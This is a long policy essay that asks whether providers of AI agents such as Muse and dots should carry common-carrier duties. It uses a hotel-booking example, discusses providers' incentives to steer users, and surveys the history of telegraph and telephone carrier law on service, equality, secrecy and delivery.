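# Should AI agents that act as intermediaries carry common-carrier duties?

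## AI agents that stand between people and services

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that performs tasks for a user, such as reading her mail, comparing offers, filling in forms, buying things and answering messages. The company that operates the agent (the agent provider) can see much of what passes between the user and the people and businesses she deals with, and can influence the outcome. Telegraph and telephone companies once had a similar position, and the law made them common carriers, meaning businesses that must serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms. Lawyers, regulators and companies now disagree about whether agent providers should have similar duties.

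Agents grew out of chatbots. A chatbot can draft an email for the user to send. An agent could in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it without further help (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, considers an assistant an agent once it can plan actions and carry them out on outside systems with little or no intervention from the user (*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, 2026).

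An AI agent works in a loop. The user's request goes to a model, usually on the agent provider's servers. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page or searching a mailbox. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. Some shops and mail services let agents connect through a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic first developed. Elsewhere, the agent opens a browser and clicks through the site as a person would. Either way, nearly every step passes through software that the agent provider controls.

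Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent, in the US in September 2026 (Meta, 2026). People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel and negotiate for them. OpenAI launched its own consumer agents, called dots, the same month for Pro subscribers. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended them in December to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost.

### One hotel booking, step by step

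Suppose Ruth has a work trip to Lyon. She asks her agent to find the dates in her email, book a hotel for under $200 a night and send the confirmation to Daniel, a colleague travelling with her.

The agent starts with Ruth's mailbox, and she decides how far its access goes. Meta, for example, lets Muse users allow it to read mail but not send it. But permission to read usually covers far more than the one message with the dates, including her bank's letters, a reminder from her doctor and years of messages from people who thought they were writing to Ruth alone. The agent also selects which messages to use, and if it overlooks a later email that moved the meeting by a day, Ruth gets a room for the wrong nights. It keeps records too, on terms that differ between products. A Muse user can tell it to forget a particular thing, but *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026) reports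 that users of dots cannot delete its memories one by one. The provider's own staff may also be able to see the data. Meta has announced a later version of Muse that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which suggests that Meta could access the data in the version it launched.

The provider has the most room to influence the result in the next step, the search for a hotel. Its training of the model, its instructions to the agent and its business deals all affect which sites the agent searches, how many hotels it shows Ruth and in what order. Her choice of agent may matter a good deal, since ChatGPT and Google's Gemini drew on largely different websites when the French authority asked them shopping and travel questions. Ruth may see three hotels in a city that has hundreds. The others lose the booking without learning that anyone was looking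 for a room, so they cannot complain. A provider could also leave out a booking site because the site is unsafe or because the two companies are in a dispute.

Then the agent books and pays. In the US, Plus and Pro subscribers approve a dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which issues a one-time card so that the hotel never gets the real card number. Muse can also use Ruth's passwords without seeing them. Her approval is a real but limited check on the last step, because she can judge the chosen hotel and its price but learns little about the hotels the agent passed over. The agent might also change a detail she did not think to specify, such as by taking a cheaper, nonrefundable rate.

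The provider can also refuse at this stage. In Muse, a second program called Sentinel must approve anything the agent does before it reaches the internet. This is a sensible defence against fraud and data theft, but it would also let a provider block a booking with a company it would rather not send business to, and an outsider might not be able to tell which reason was behind a refusal. The hotel also learns less about a guest who books through an agent. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, notes in its English summary, *AI agents*, that shopping sites lose access to behavioural data when purchases go through an agent.

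Last, the agent writes to Daniel. Because it composes the message, it could leave out the cancellation terms, add a line recommending the same hotel, delay the message or decline to send it. Muse asks its user before it sends an email, but it doesn't ask the recipient. When Daniel replies that he will arrive late because of a hospital appointment, the agent reads that too, and the provider may store it, although Daniel never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know that Ruth uses one. Agents will probably become more visible to correspondents soon, because OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, which would let Ruth copy her agent into the conversation.

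All of this describes what a provider could do, and is not evidence that any provider adds lines to people's messages or punishes hotels. But it does show how many interests one small errand involves. Ruth wants a good room at a low price, the hotel wants to fill its rooms at a high price, rival hotels want a chance to compete, and Daniel would like his medical appointment to stay between colleagues. An agent that serves its user well will sometimes cost a shop money. For example, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists the job of noticing that a TV the user bought has since dropped in price by $300 and, once she approves, starting a refund request.

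Someone who acts for another person, such as a broker or an estate agent, may know things that person does not and may want something different. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) apply the idea to AI agents, which differ from human agents because a company typically builds and manages them. Ruth's agent has no career or commission of its own to protect, but its provider has interests that may conflict with hers, and one provider may run millions of such agents at once.

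### How many people, and whose agents

ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that the Autorité de la concurrence cites.

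The French authority uses "AI agent" to include ordinary chatbots, so the 84% share reflects whose software people consult much more than whose software spends their money. The order among the leaders is also unsettled. Fortune (2026) reported data from Apptopia, another research firm, showing that ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. A market in which the leader can lose a third of its share in a year is unlike the old telephone monopoly, even if three companies hold most of it.

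Buying through agents is still rare. In July 2026 the French authority found no company in France whose agent could complete a purchase without the user. AI checkout accounted for under 1% of payments on Black Friday that November, according to 송. Some early results from the US were also discouraging. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that Walmart's checkout inside ChatGPT turned shoppers into buyers at about a third of the rate of ordinary links to its site.

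Less than 5% of traffic to French shopping sites comes from AI agents today, and the Autorité de la concurrence thinks the share could reach 20 to 25% by 2030. In the US, the consultancy Bain expects purchases that agents start, influence or complete to total hundreds of billions of dollars by then, though "influence" could cover a shopper who asked one question and bought elsewhere. Duties on the paying half of Ruth's errand would therefore apply mostly to a market that people expect to develop. Agents already do the recommending half, because a chatbot can suggest a hotel without a payment system.

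### Who pays the provider

How far a provider's interests diverge from Ruth's depends heavily on where its money comes from.

Subscriptions are the simplest case. Most providers offer a free basic service and charge for more. Muse, for example, is free for most people, with plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. A provider funded by Ruth's subscription has no reason to care which hotel she picks, and it loses her as a customer if she is unhappy. The remaining conflict is over how much work the agent does, because agents are costly to run. The consultancy EY, quoted by the Autorité de la concurrence, estimated the average cost of a complex task organised by an agent at $1.20 in 2026. At that rate about seventeen tasks would use up a $20 monthly fee, and the provider would make more money if the agent compared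 four hotels instead of forty. Charging by use, as Anthropic has done with business subscribers since April 2026, creates the opposite incentive, because longer work brings in more money.

Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for a subscription, so money from another source has to cover the cost of serving the rest.

AI providers have split over advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US in January 2026. According to The Keyword, they were labelled and appeared below answers for people on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan. Perplexity, the AI search company, ended its own trials early that year because it feared losing users' trust. Anthropic said in February that it intended to keep its assistant Claude free of advertising.

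A labelled advertisement under an answer does limited harm, because the user can see it and scroll past. An agent that books a room may have nowhere to show an advertisement, and then the most valuable thing left to sell is the choice of hotel. OpenAI mostly avoids this problem for now, because its December expansion brought dots to paying plans, while its advertising trials covered the cheapest plans. Meta's position is more delicate, because it earns most of its revenue from advertising and gives Muse away to most users. It says that Muse does not share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems. That promise is valuable, but it covers only information leaving the agent, and Meta's launch announcement does not promise that no one can pay to influence what Muse recommends.

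Commissions, a cut of each sale the agent brings about, create the sharpest conflict. Suppose two hotels suit Ruth equally well, one at $170 a night and one at $190, and only the $190 hotel pays the provider a 10% commission. If the provider chooses that hotel, it earns $19 a night and Ruth pays $20 more. The price is still under her $200 limit, so nothing looks wrong to her. This is called steering, which means moving a user's choice toward an option for reasons other than her interests or instructions. If the provider owned the $190 hotel's booking site, this would be self-preferencing, which is steering toward the provider's own products or those of its affiliates. Charging every hotel the same commission rate would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the provider would still earn more from expensive rooms.

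An agent could favour some businesses even if they don't pay for each sale. Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, worries that agents will favour companies that pay for placement, sign licensing deals or connect their systems directly to the AI provider's. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and benefits when businesses are easy to find on the open web, but the concern is plausible. For example, under the shopping standard that OpenAI developed with Stripe, merchants apply to join and submit their catalogues. A small hotel that never applied could be at a disadvantage even if nobody meant to exclude it.

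### Three questions and three answers

People who argue about agents often run together questions that need separate answers.

One question is what the provider owes its users. Ruth wants to know whether her agent searched properly, whether anyone paid to influence the result, and who can read her mail.

Another is what the provider owes third-party services, meaning the shops, banks, platforms and publishers an agent deals with, and correspondents like Daniel. Sine's complaint belongs here, as does that of the rival hotel that never reached the shortlist. The hotel's complaint could be fair even if Ruth is delighted with her room.

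The last question is what those services owe the agent. Rules for agent providers would not stop a hotel's website from blocking Ruth's agent and insisting that she book in person. Nor would they have stopped Meta from restricting rival assistants' access to WhatsApp, which it did until the European Commission ordered it to reopen the service.

The answers can conflict. Ruth wants her agent to act on her behalf and disfavour noisy or overpriced hotels, but a strict duty to treat all hotels alike would interfere with that.

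There are three main positions. The first is that agent providers should have carrier duties much like those of telegraph and telephone companies. Providers would have to serve everyone, favour no user or service for reasons of their own, keep what they see confidential, and deliver what the user sends or orders without blocking or altering it. The second is that a provider should owe its user a duty of loyalty, as a lawyer or trustee does, and act for the user's benefit rather than its own or a paying third party's. Under the third, providers would decide how their agents choose and what they refuse, subject to the competition, consumer and privacy law that already applies to them, and users would be expected to leave a provider that served them badly.

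If Ruth's agent picks the $190 hotel for the commission, both Ruth and the cheaper hotel have a grievance under the first position, but only Ruth has one under the second. Under the third, either of them would have to show that the provider had deceived Ruth or broken some other general law.

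## The duties law placed on telegraph and telephone companies

Common carriers carry people, goods or messages for anyone who pays. Their duties began with ferries and inns, centuries before the telegraph. When telegraph lines spread across the US in the 1840s, courts and legislatures borrowed from the older rules, relaxed one of them considerably and added a duty of secrecy that resembled the protection of the mail. These duties came from several sources and were never put into a single code. Judges created the duty to serve, state legislatures passed the earliest secrecy rules, and in 1968 a federal agency established the general right to attach one's own equipment to a telephone line. A proposal to give AI agents "carrier duties" therefore involves several rules that developed over more than a century, and a legislature could adopt some without the others.

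### Ferries, inns and the duty to serve

In 1348 a ferryman on the Humber estuary in northern England overloaded his boat with horses, and a customer's mare died. The court held the ferryman liable because he had undertaken to carry the mare safely and had done it badly. The customer had seemed to have no case in the king's courts, since he had no sealed contract and the ferryman had used no violence. *Off the Rails* (Ray, 2024) traces the law of "public callings" to this decision. Under this law, someone who practised a trade for the public, such as a smith or a surgeon, had in effect promised everyone to do it with care, so a customer could sue without proving any special promise.

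Carriers and innkeepers also had to accept customers. Scholars disagree about whether tailors and surgeons ever had that duty, but in 1694 an English court held a carrier liable for refusing goods. Judges usually justified the duty by pointing to travellers' weak position. In an 1835 case about an innkeeper who turned a man away after midnight, the judge reasoned that a traveller far from home, on bad roads, needed an inn most at that hour. Guests and shippers also had little chance of catching a dishonest host or carrier, so the law held innkeepers and carriers liable for lost property even when nobody could show carelessness. Carriers also had to charge reasonable prices. Anyone a carrier turned away could sue for damages without needing a statute or regulator.

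Ray identifies a second group of businesses with similar duties: companies that used powers only government could give, such as a legal monopoly or the right to take private land for a route. Courts treated the grant as a bargain in which the company owed equal service to the whole public in return. Railways belonged to both groups. Telegraph companies, in Ray's account, belonged only to the second, because they ran wires across other people's land but never had custody of anyone's goods. An agent provider accepts nearly anyone who signs up, but it would probably fit neither group because it moves no goods and strings no wires.

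In *Uncommon Carriage*, Reid (2024) argues that there is no general law of common carriage, only separate sets of rules that grew up around particular technologies. The telegraph cases give him some support. In 1894 the Supreme Court wrote that telegraph companies "are not common carriers", but in the same paragraph it required them to serve all customers alike. Seven years later it upheld a jury verdict in a case where the trial judge had called Western Union a common carrier. Congress eventually settled the label by statute, though the Communications Act of 1934 uses a circular definition, in which a common carrier is anyone engaged as a common carrier for hire. The old cases are a better guide to what the duties required than to which new businesses should have them.

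### What the companies got in return

Telegraph companies had a duty to serve, but not the strict liability that ferries and inns had. The leading case is *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1894. Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, telegraphed his buyer in Kansas in a private code in which "bay" meant "I have bought". The letters a and u differed by one dot in telegraph code, and an operator along the way took down "buy". The buyer, who had instructions to stop at 50,000 pounds of wool and wait, bought about 300,000 pounds more. Primrose lost over $20,000 when he settled with the sellers.

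Primrose had paid $1.15 for the message. The terms on the back of Western Union's form limited the company's liability for an ordinary message to the price of sending it. For an additional half of that price, Western Union would have telegraphed the message back to the first office for comparison and accepted liability of up to fifty times the total charge. The comparison would probably have caught the mistake, but the liability limit would still have been less than $90. Full protection required insurance, which for distances over a thousand miles was priced at 2% of the insured sum, or roughly $400 for a loss of this size. Primrose had bought neither the comparison nor the insurance, and he testified that he did not remember reading the back of the form.

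The Court upheld the limit on damages. It reasoned that a carrier of goods can ask what they are worth and charge accordingly, while a telegraph company handles a string of symbols whose importance only the sender knows. Companies could cap damages for negligence if the cap was reasonable, but they could not exempt themselves from liability for it altogether. Several state decisions that the Court quoted with approval would not have let a cap cover fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

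This result was contested, and Maine's highest court had thrown out a nearly identical clause, asking why a company should charge extra to guard against its own carelessness. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Tyler, Ullman & Co. v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* of 1871 treats a telegraph company as a servant of the public that must transmit the message as the customer delivered it. Maine's objection still seems good, because only Western Union could watch the operators.

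The companies had other privileges. *Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) describes common carriage as a deal in which the government offers rights of way, a protected market or immunity from some lawsuits, and the carrier gives up its freedom to choose among customers and messages. The immunity traditionally covered defamation suits over what customers sent. Candeub, who had acted as a lawyer in suits against Twitter over discrimination, uses the idea to argue for similar duties on internet platforms. The idea fits the history of the telegraph better than that of the ferry, because medieval ferrymen were liable for more than other tradesmen.

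The practical case for capping liability is still strong. A company that must accept every message cannot refuse the risky ones, and if it were also liable for every consequence, it would have to charge all its customers more to cover losses like Primrose's on wool. An agent provider with a duty to serve would probably ask for a similar cap. Under that cap, if Ruth's agent booked her hotel for the wrong week, she might recover only a month's subscription and have to pay for the room herself.

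### Equal treatment on the wires

A merchant who heard of a price change before his rivals could trade on it, so a place in the telegraph queue was worth money. New York's telegraph act of 1848 required companies to accept messages from any person and from other telegraph lines, and to send them impartially and in the order received. A customer could recover $100 for each violation. The act made a large exception for newspapers, which could arrange to have news of general interest sent out of turn. By the late 1870s such laws were common among the states.

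Congress used the same principle in 1860 in *An Act to facilitate Communication between the Atlantic and Pacific States*, known as the Pacific Telegraph Act. The act invited bids to build a line from Missouri to San Francisco and offered the winner up to $40,000 a year for ten years, plus the use of unoccupied public land. In exchange, the winner had to open the line to all citizens at the regular charges, capped at $3 for ten words. Messages from individuals, companies and connecting telegraph lines had to be "impartially transmitted in the order of their reception", except that government messages went first.

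Supporters of neutrality for newer networks often cite this law. Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), traces the entry of non-discrimination in telecommunications into American law to this act. The act was an early and clear statement of the idea, but it was also a subsidy contract for one line. Its text gave no remedy to a customer whose message lost its place, and provided only that the government would stop paying contractors who broke their contract. The company had agreed to the terms in advance and received land and money for them, which makes the act a weaker precedent for imposing duties on a business that has received neither.

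Courts extended the duty of equal treatment to telephone companies. In *Delaware & A. Telegraph & Telephone Co. v. State of Delaware* (3d Cir. 1892), a telephone company served Western Union but not a competing telegraph company, the Postal Telegraph Cable Company. The court held that telephone companies must provide equal facilities to everyone in the classes they undertake to serve, and that patents on the equipment did not excuse them from this duty. The duty covered only those classes, so a company could still decide what kind of business it was in.

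The U.S. Supreme Court's *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Call Publishing Company* (1901) gives the fullest account of what equality meant. Two newspapers in Lincoln, Nebraska, received Associated Press reports over Western Union's wires. The Daily Call paid $5 a month for each hundred words a day, while its competitor, the State Journal, paid $1.50. The Call's contract covered 1,500 words a day, so it paid $75 a month; at the Journal's rate it would have paid $22.50. Western Union's main defence was that Nebraska could not regulate the service because it crossed state lines, and that no law applied at all because Congress had passed no rule on the point. The Court rejected this and held that common-law principles governed interstate business too.

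A carrier that had to treat its customers equally could still charge less for a service that cost less to provide, such as night work as opposed to day work, as long as the difference in price bore a reasonable relation to the difference in service. A customer who objected had to prove that the price difference was unreasonable. The Call lost its first verdict because it had shown different prices and different conditions but no evidence connecting the two, and the jury at the second trial heard that the law presumed the company had set its rates fairly. The newspaper sued in April 1891, and its win became final in April 1901. Unlike the Call, the hotels missing from Ruth's shortlist would not know what their competitors paid.

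Lawsuits were a poor way to police a national network, since a dispute over one newspaper's bill took ten years. In the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, Congress brought interstate telegraph, telephone and cable companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated railways. Their charges had to be just and reasonable, but they could set different rates for different classes of message, such as day, night, press, repeated and unrepeated. The act also strengthened the companies' limits on liability. *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Esteve Brothers & Company* (1921) concerned an error in a message from Spain to New Orleans. The company had filed its liability cap with the commission as part of its rates. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the cap bound the customer whether or not he had agreed to it, because everyone had to pay the same lawful rate on the same terms. Customers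 therefore could not bargain for better cover, even though the rule was meant to protect them from favouritism.

The Interstate Commerce Commission spent most of its effort on railways and seldom examined telephone or telegraph rates. Congress transferred regulation of telephone and telegraph companies to the new FCC in the Communications Act of 1934, whose central provisions remain in force. Under section 201, a carrier must provide service on reasonable request and keep its charges and practices just and reasonable, and the FCC can order it to connect with other carriers. Section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination in "like" services, as well as undue preference for any person, group or place. A customer can complain to the FCC or sue in federal court for damages and legal fees, but cannot do both. Most of the later litigation, including the long dispute over net neutrality,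 has concerned which services count as carriage.

### Western Union, the Associated Press and the election of 1876

People who argue for duties on communications companies often cite Western Union as an example of what happens without them. Western Union dominated the American telegraph after 1866 and was closely allied with the Associated Press (AP), through which newspapers shared news. The AP sent its reports over Western Union's lines at low rates, so both had reason to keep competitors out. Both also leaned Republican. In the 1876 presidential election, the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote, but disputed returns from several states left the result open for months. The Republican, Rutherford Hayes, finally won by one electoral vote.

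The legal scholar Tim Wu made the strongest accusation against Western Union in *The Master Switch* (2010). He argues, in a passage reproduced by Dialogic (2013), that Hayes might never have become president if the company had not secretly given his side access to his rivals' telegrams while promising customers to keep every message "strictly private and confidential".

On election night, according to the version of Wu's account that History News Network retells, Western Union leaked a telegram to the New York Times showing that Democrats were not yet sure they had won, and this persuaded Republicans to fight on. Other accounts suggest that the Times didn't need the leak to learn of the Democrats' doubts. Lasar (2011), who is no defender of Western Union, writes that prominent Democrats contacted the Times to ask for the latest results, and that its managing editor, John Reid, concluded they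 were unsure of victory. Hoogenboom, in *Disputed Election*, attributes Reid's hopes to encouraging reports from four states and a hint of Democratic uncertainty.

The accusation about the following months is more serious and more plausible. According to Lasar, Western Union secretly gave leading Democrats' telegrams to the AP's general agent, William Henry Smith, who passed the information to Hayes's camp. Smith was a friend of Hayes and worked hard for his election, so he had both motive and opportunity. That does not establish how many telegrams he saw or whether they changed anything. House Democrats set up a committee in 1878 to discredit Hayes's victory, and they had every reason to look for such evidence. According to American Heritage, the committee found no substantial evidence linking Hayes to any irregularity and cast more doubt on Tilden's conduct than on his.

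The best-documented breach of telegraph privacy came too late to affect the 1876 election, but it hurt the Democrats' reputation. Congress subpoenaed both parties' telegrams from Western Union during the dispute over the result. A few years later, as another article in American Heritage recounts, copies from the company's files reached the press and revealed that Democrats had tried to bribe the state boards that certified the votes. The leak most likely came through the congressional investigators. The episode is good evidence that a store of other people's messages is politically valuable and hard to keep secret, but it does little to support the claim that a telegraph company chose a president.

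### Who could read a telegram

Telegraph operators had to read every telegram to send it, whereas a letter could travel sealed. Early telegraphers preferred to treat secrecy as a matter of professional honour and resisted legal remedies, according to Technology's Stories (2014). Many legislatures nevertheless made disclosure a crime. In Missouri, for example, a telegraph employee who wilfully revealed a message to anyone but the addressee committed a misdemeanour, and the company faced a separate penalty.

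Companies also kept copies of messages, which they needed to answer claims like Primrose's. In that case, the operators' copies showed that the error arose between two offices in Kansas. Technology's Stories describes an early requirement to preserve all messages for three years. These records could show whether a company had done its job, but other people wanted to read them too. If an agent provider logged each step its agent took so that Ruth could check whether it searched honestly, others would be tempted to read those logs as well.

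By the 1870s courts and legislators were regularly demanding telegrams as evidence. According to *The Legal Status of Telegrams*, a newspaper article of the period, the House Judiciary Committee saw no limit on Congress's power to compel them, and a St. Louis appeals court claimed the same power for the courts. In *United States v. Hunter*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, a federal grand jury had demanded every telegram that one office sent or received between 6 and 20 November 1881.

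Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge and a leading writer on the US Constitution, thought it unlawful for courts to force telegraph companies to hand over private telegrams. Cooley (1879), in *Inviolability of Telegraphic Correspondence*, argued that businesses and families in an emergency had to use the telegraph, so they had not freely accepted the risk of exposure. In his view, state secrecy laws established a public policy, and a judge who had a telegram read out in court violated that policy as much as an operator who showed one to a neighbour. He also relied on English cases of the 1760s against officials who had broken into a critic's desk and taken his papers, arguing that forcing a custodian to hand over private correspondence did the same injury. He added that telegrams were so expensive that people cut every spare word, and strangers could easily misread what remained.

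Cooley addressed the objection that criminals would use the telegraph in perfect safety. He argued that they could already use the mail that way, because the law protected sealed letters even from officers looking for evidence of crime. Nobody could find the criminals' letters without opening far more letters from innocent people.

In *Ex parte Brown* (1880), the Missouri Supreme Court rejected Cooley's main argument and held that telegrams had no special protection. A Western Union manager had refused to search for fifteen months of telegrams to and from a list of named people. The court reasoned that the government ran the mail but not the telegraph, that Missouri's own secrecy law made an exception for courts, and that the legislature would have to say so if telegrams deserved the same protection as letters. Its reading of the statute is hard to fault. But the court shared Cooley's fear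 of indiscriminate searches and ordered the manager's release. It held that a demand for telegrams had to identify them reasonably well, by date, title, substance or subject, and be supported by a showing that they mattered to a pending case.

American law has kept to roughly that compromise, under which a carrier must keep customers' secrets from the curious and from its own business partners but surrender them to a sufficiently specific legal demand. Section 605 of the 1934 Act made secrecy a federal rule. As first enacted, it barred anyone who helped transmit an interstate message from revealing its contents, or even its existence, except to the addressee and a few others, or in response to a subpoena or other lawful demand. It also prohibited outsiders from intercepting a message and disclosing it. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court applied this ban to federal agents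 and excluded their wiretap evidence from a trial. The Justice Department responded by interpreting the section as forbidding interception only when it was followed by disclosure outside the government, and kept tapping telephones.

In the worst known failure, from 1945 to 1975, RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International gave US intelligence agencies access to most of the international telegrams that left or passed through the country. The Church Committee, a Senate investigation, exposed the programme, code-named SHAMROCK, but the Justice Department prosecuted no one. Senders could not complain because they did not know their telegrams were being copied, and the government, which was supposed to enforce section 605, was receiving the copies.

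### When a telephone company may listen

Telephone companies have legitimate reasons to hear some calls, since operators have to know whether a connection works and engineers may have to trace a fault. The Wiretap Act of 1968 therefore contains a specific rule for these companies, now at 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(i).

The rule lets employees of a communications provider intercept, use or disclose a communication in the normal course of their work if doing so is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. But a provider of "wire communication service to the public" may not use "service observing or random monitoring" except for mechanical or service quality checks. A telephone company can therefore sample calls to find out whether the lines are clear, but not to learn what its customers are interested in. Violations are crimes, and victims can sue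 for damages, which the statute sets at $10,000 or more in many cases, even without proof of a loss.

Companies' power to monitor calls to protect their property has been harder to limit. In *Bubis v. United States* (1967), decided under section 605, a federal appeals court accepted that a telephone company could listen for people using electronic devices to avoid paying for calls, but held that recording all of one suspect's calls for months went too far. In 1975, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch revealed that AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly, had secretly scanned more than 30 million long-distance calls for the same kind of fraud between 1964 and 1970, and had recorded parts of more than a million. Most of the callers had done nothing wrong, and none of them could have discovered the monitoring on their own.

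In the statute, "wire communication" means communication that includes the human voice. Congress extended the first part of the rule to companies that carry email and other text in 1986, but the ban on random monitoring does not apply to them.

Call records can be revealing even without the conversation. Frequent calls to a cancer clinic, for example, suggest an illness. Congress added Section 222 to the Communications Act in 1996, as it opened local telephone service to competition. The section covers information that a carrier has only because it provides the service, including whom a customer calls, from where and how much. Without the customer's approval, the carrier may use or disclose individual records only to provide that service and whatever is necessary to it, with exceptions for billing, fraud and emergencies. If a carrier receives information from a competitor in order to connect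 a call, it may not use that information for its own marketing.

Enforcement again came late. In 2024 the FCC fined AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon almost $200 million in total for selling access to customers' locations to intermediaries, which resold it. Journalists had exposed the trade six years earlier. The carriers contested the fines in court, arguing among other things that an agency could not impose them without a jury.

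### Delivering what the customer sent

The duty not to interfere began as part of the duty to serve, because accepting a message is worth little if the company may then change it or fail to send it. In 1871 the Illinois court required the company to transmit the message correctly, as delivered. This duty concerned the company's conduct, not the content, and it left the operator almost no room for moral judgment. Cooley reported that an Indiana court had held that an operator had no more authority to refuse a telegram because of the sender's immoral purpose than a postmaster had to hold back a letter. Some legislatures created exceptions.

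A 1961 federal gambling law shows how such an exception can work. If a law enforcement agency notifies a carrier in writing that a customer is using a line to transmit illegal bets or betting information, the carrier must disconnect the line after giving the customer reasonable notice. The carrier is not liable for complying, and the customer can ask a court to restore the line. The telephone company does not have to listen for bets or decide what counts as one. This arrangement suits a company that only connects calls, but it would be slow protection against an agent about to send someone's savings to a fraudster.

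For most of the twentieth century AT&T also controlled what its customers could attach to their telephones. Its rules banned any device it had not supplied, even the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1956, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

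Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, a cradle that linked an ordinary telephone handset to a two-way radio so that a worker in an oil field could talk to someone on the telephone network. It had no direct electrical connection to the telephone line. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned customers that using the device broke its rules. He sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court referred the question about those rules to the FCC.

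In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC found that Carter's device did not harm the network and that AT&T's ban was unreasonable under section 201 and discriminatory under section 202. It struck down the whole ban, not just its application to Carter. AT&T could still exclude equipment that caused damage, but it could no longer assume that all equipment made by others would do so. Customers then gained the right to attach answering machines, modems and other companies' telephones, and consumers later used modems to reach the early internet.

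AT&T slowed the use of customers' own equipment by requiring many customers to rent a protective device from it to sit between that equipment and the line. In the second half of the 1970s, the FCC replaced that system with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. Safety was a reasonable concern, but raising it also served AT&T's interests because the company made its own telephones. The FCC made progress only once it had a published standard to check the safety claim against.

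The table sets out the duties with their main sources and exceptions.

| Duty | Main sources | Exceptions | Remedies | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all comers at reasonable rates | Common law of public callings; section 201 | Lack of capacity; customers who do not pay | Lawsuit for damages; FCC complaint | Liability caps left Primrose with a claim to $1.15 |
| Treat customers equally | State telegraph acts; Pacific Telegraph Act; Mann-Elkins Act; section 202 | Government priority; news reports in New York; price differences that reflect the service | $100 penalty in New York; damages; FCC orders | The Call needed ten years to win; weak oversight from 1910 to 1934 |
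| Keep messages secret | State criminal laws; section 605; Wiretap Act | Specific legal demands; work necessary to the service; quality checks; protection against fraud | Prosecution; damages; exclusion of evidence | SHAMROCK; AT&T's mass scanning of calls |
| Protect customer records | Section 222 | Customer approval; billing; fraud; emergencies | FCC fines; damages | Sale of customers' locations |
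| Deliver messages as sent | Common law; state telegraph acts | Uses that a statute makes unlawful | Damages, usually up to a cap | Customers often could not prove how an error arose |
| Allow customers' own devices | Hush-A-Phone ruling; *Carterfone* | Devices that harm the network | FCC order striking down the carrier's rule | AT&T's rented protective devices delayed open access for years |

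## The case for carrier duties on agent providers

Ruth's agent provider can see her whole hotel search, while she and the hotels see only parts of it. People who favour carrier duties think telegraph and telephone companies once posed a similar problem, and they want rules early. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warn in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench their economic and political power, which makes strong rules less likely later.

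### Does an agent provider resemble a utility?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he sees a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026), a law professor at Vanderbilt University, asks what it would mean for the law to treat it as one. He points out that utility law has covered grain elevators, slaughterhouses and even blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers decided which businesses belonged by looking for a family resemblance rather than using a checklist. Sitaraman describes three features that utilities tend to share.

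Utilities are usually a means to other ends, and so are agents. Ruth has her agent search for hotels because she wants a bed in Lyon. But accountants and spreadsheets are also means to other ends, so this similarity by itself does little to show that agents are like utilities. The comparison becomes more persuasive as people use one agent for mail, travel, shopping and banking.

They also tend to be services rather than goods. A person turned away by a shop can buy the same goods from another customer, but nobody can resell a telephone call, so the seller of a service has more power over each customer. An agent's work is also hard to resell. Ruth could ask Daniel to have his agent book her room, but his agent hasn't read her mail, as her own agent has.

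The last feature is a limit on competition. It may be cheapest for one or a few firms to serve everyone, as with water pipes. A service may become more valuable as more people join, as the telephone did. Firms in the same business may need to connect with each other, as national postal services do. Or a firm may have what Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly, which is an effective monopoly at the point of sale or over a group of users, often because switching is expensive.

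Agents fit some of these descriptions poorly. Ruth's agent doesn't become much more useful to her when Daniel gets the same one, and agents mostly deal with websites and mailboxes rather than each other. The cost of training a leading model favours large companies, but a small company can build an agent on someone else's model. The case for calling agent providers utilities therefore depends mainly on functional monopoly.

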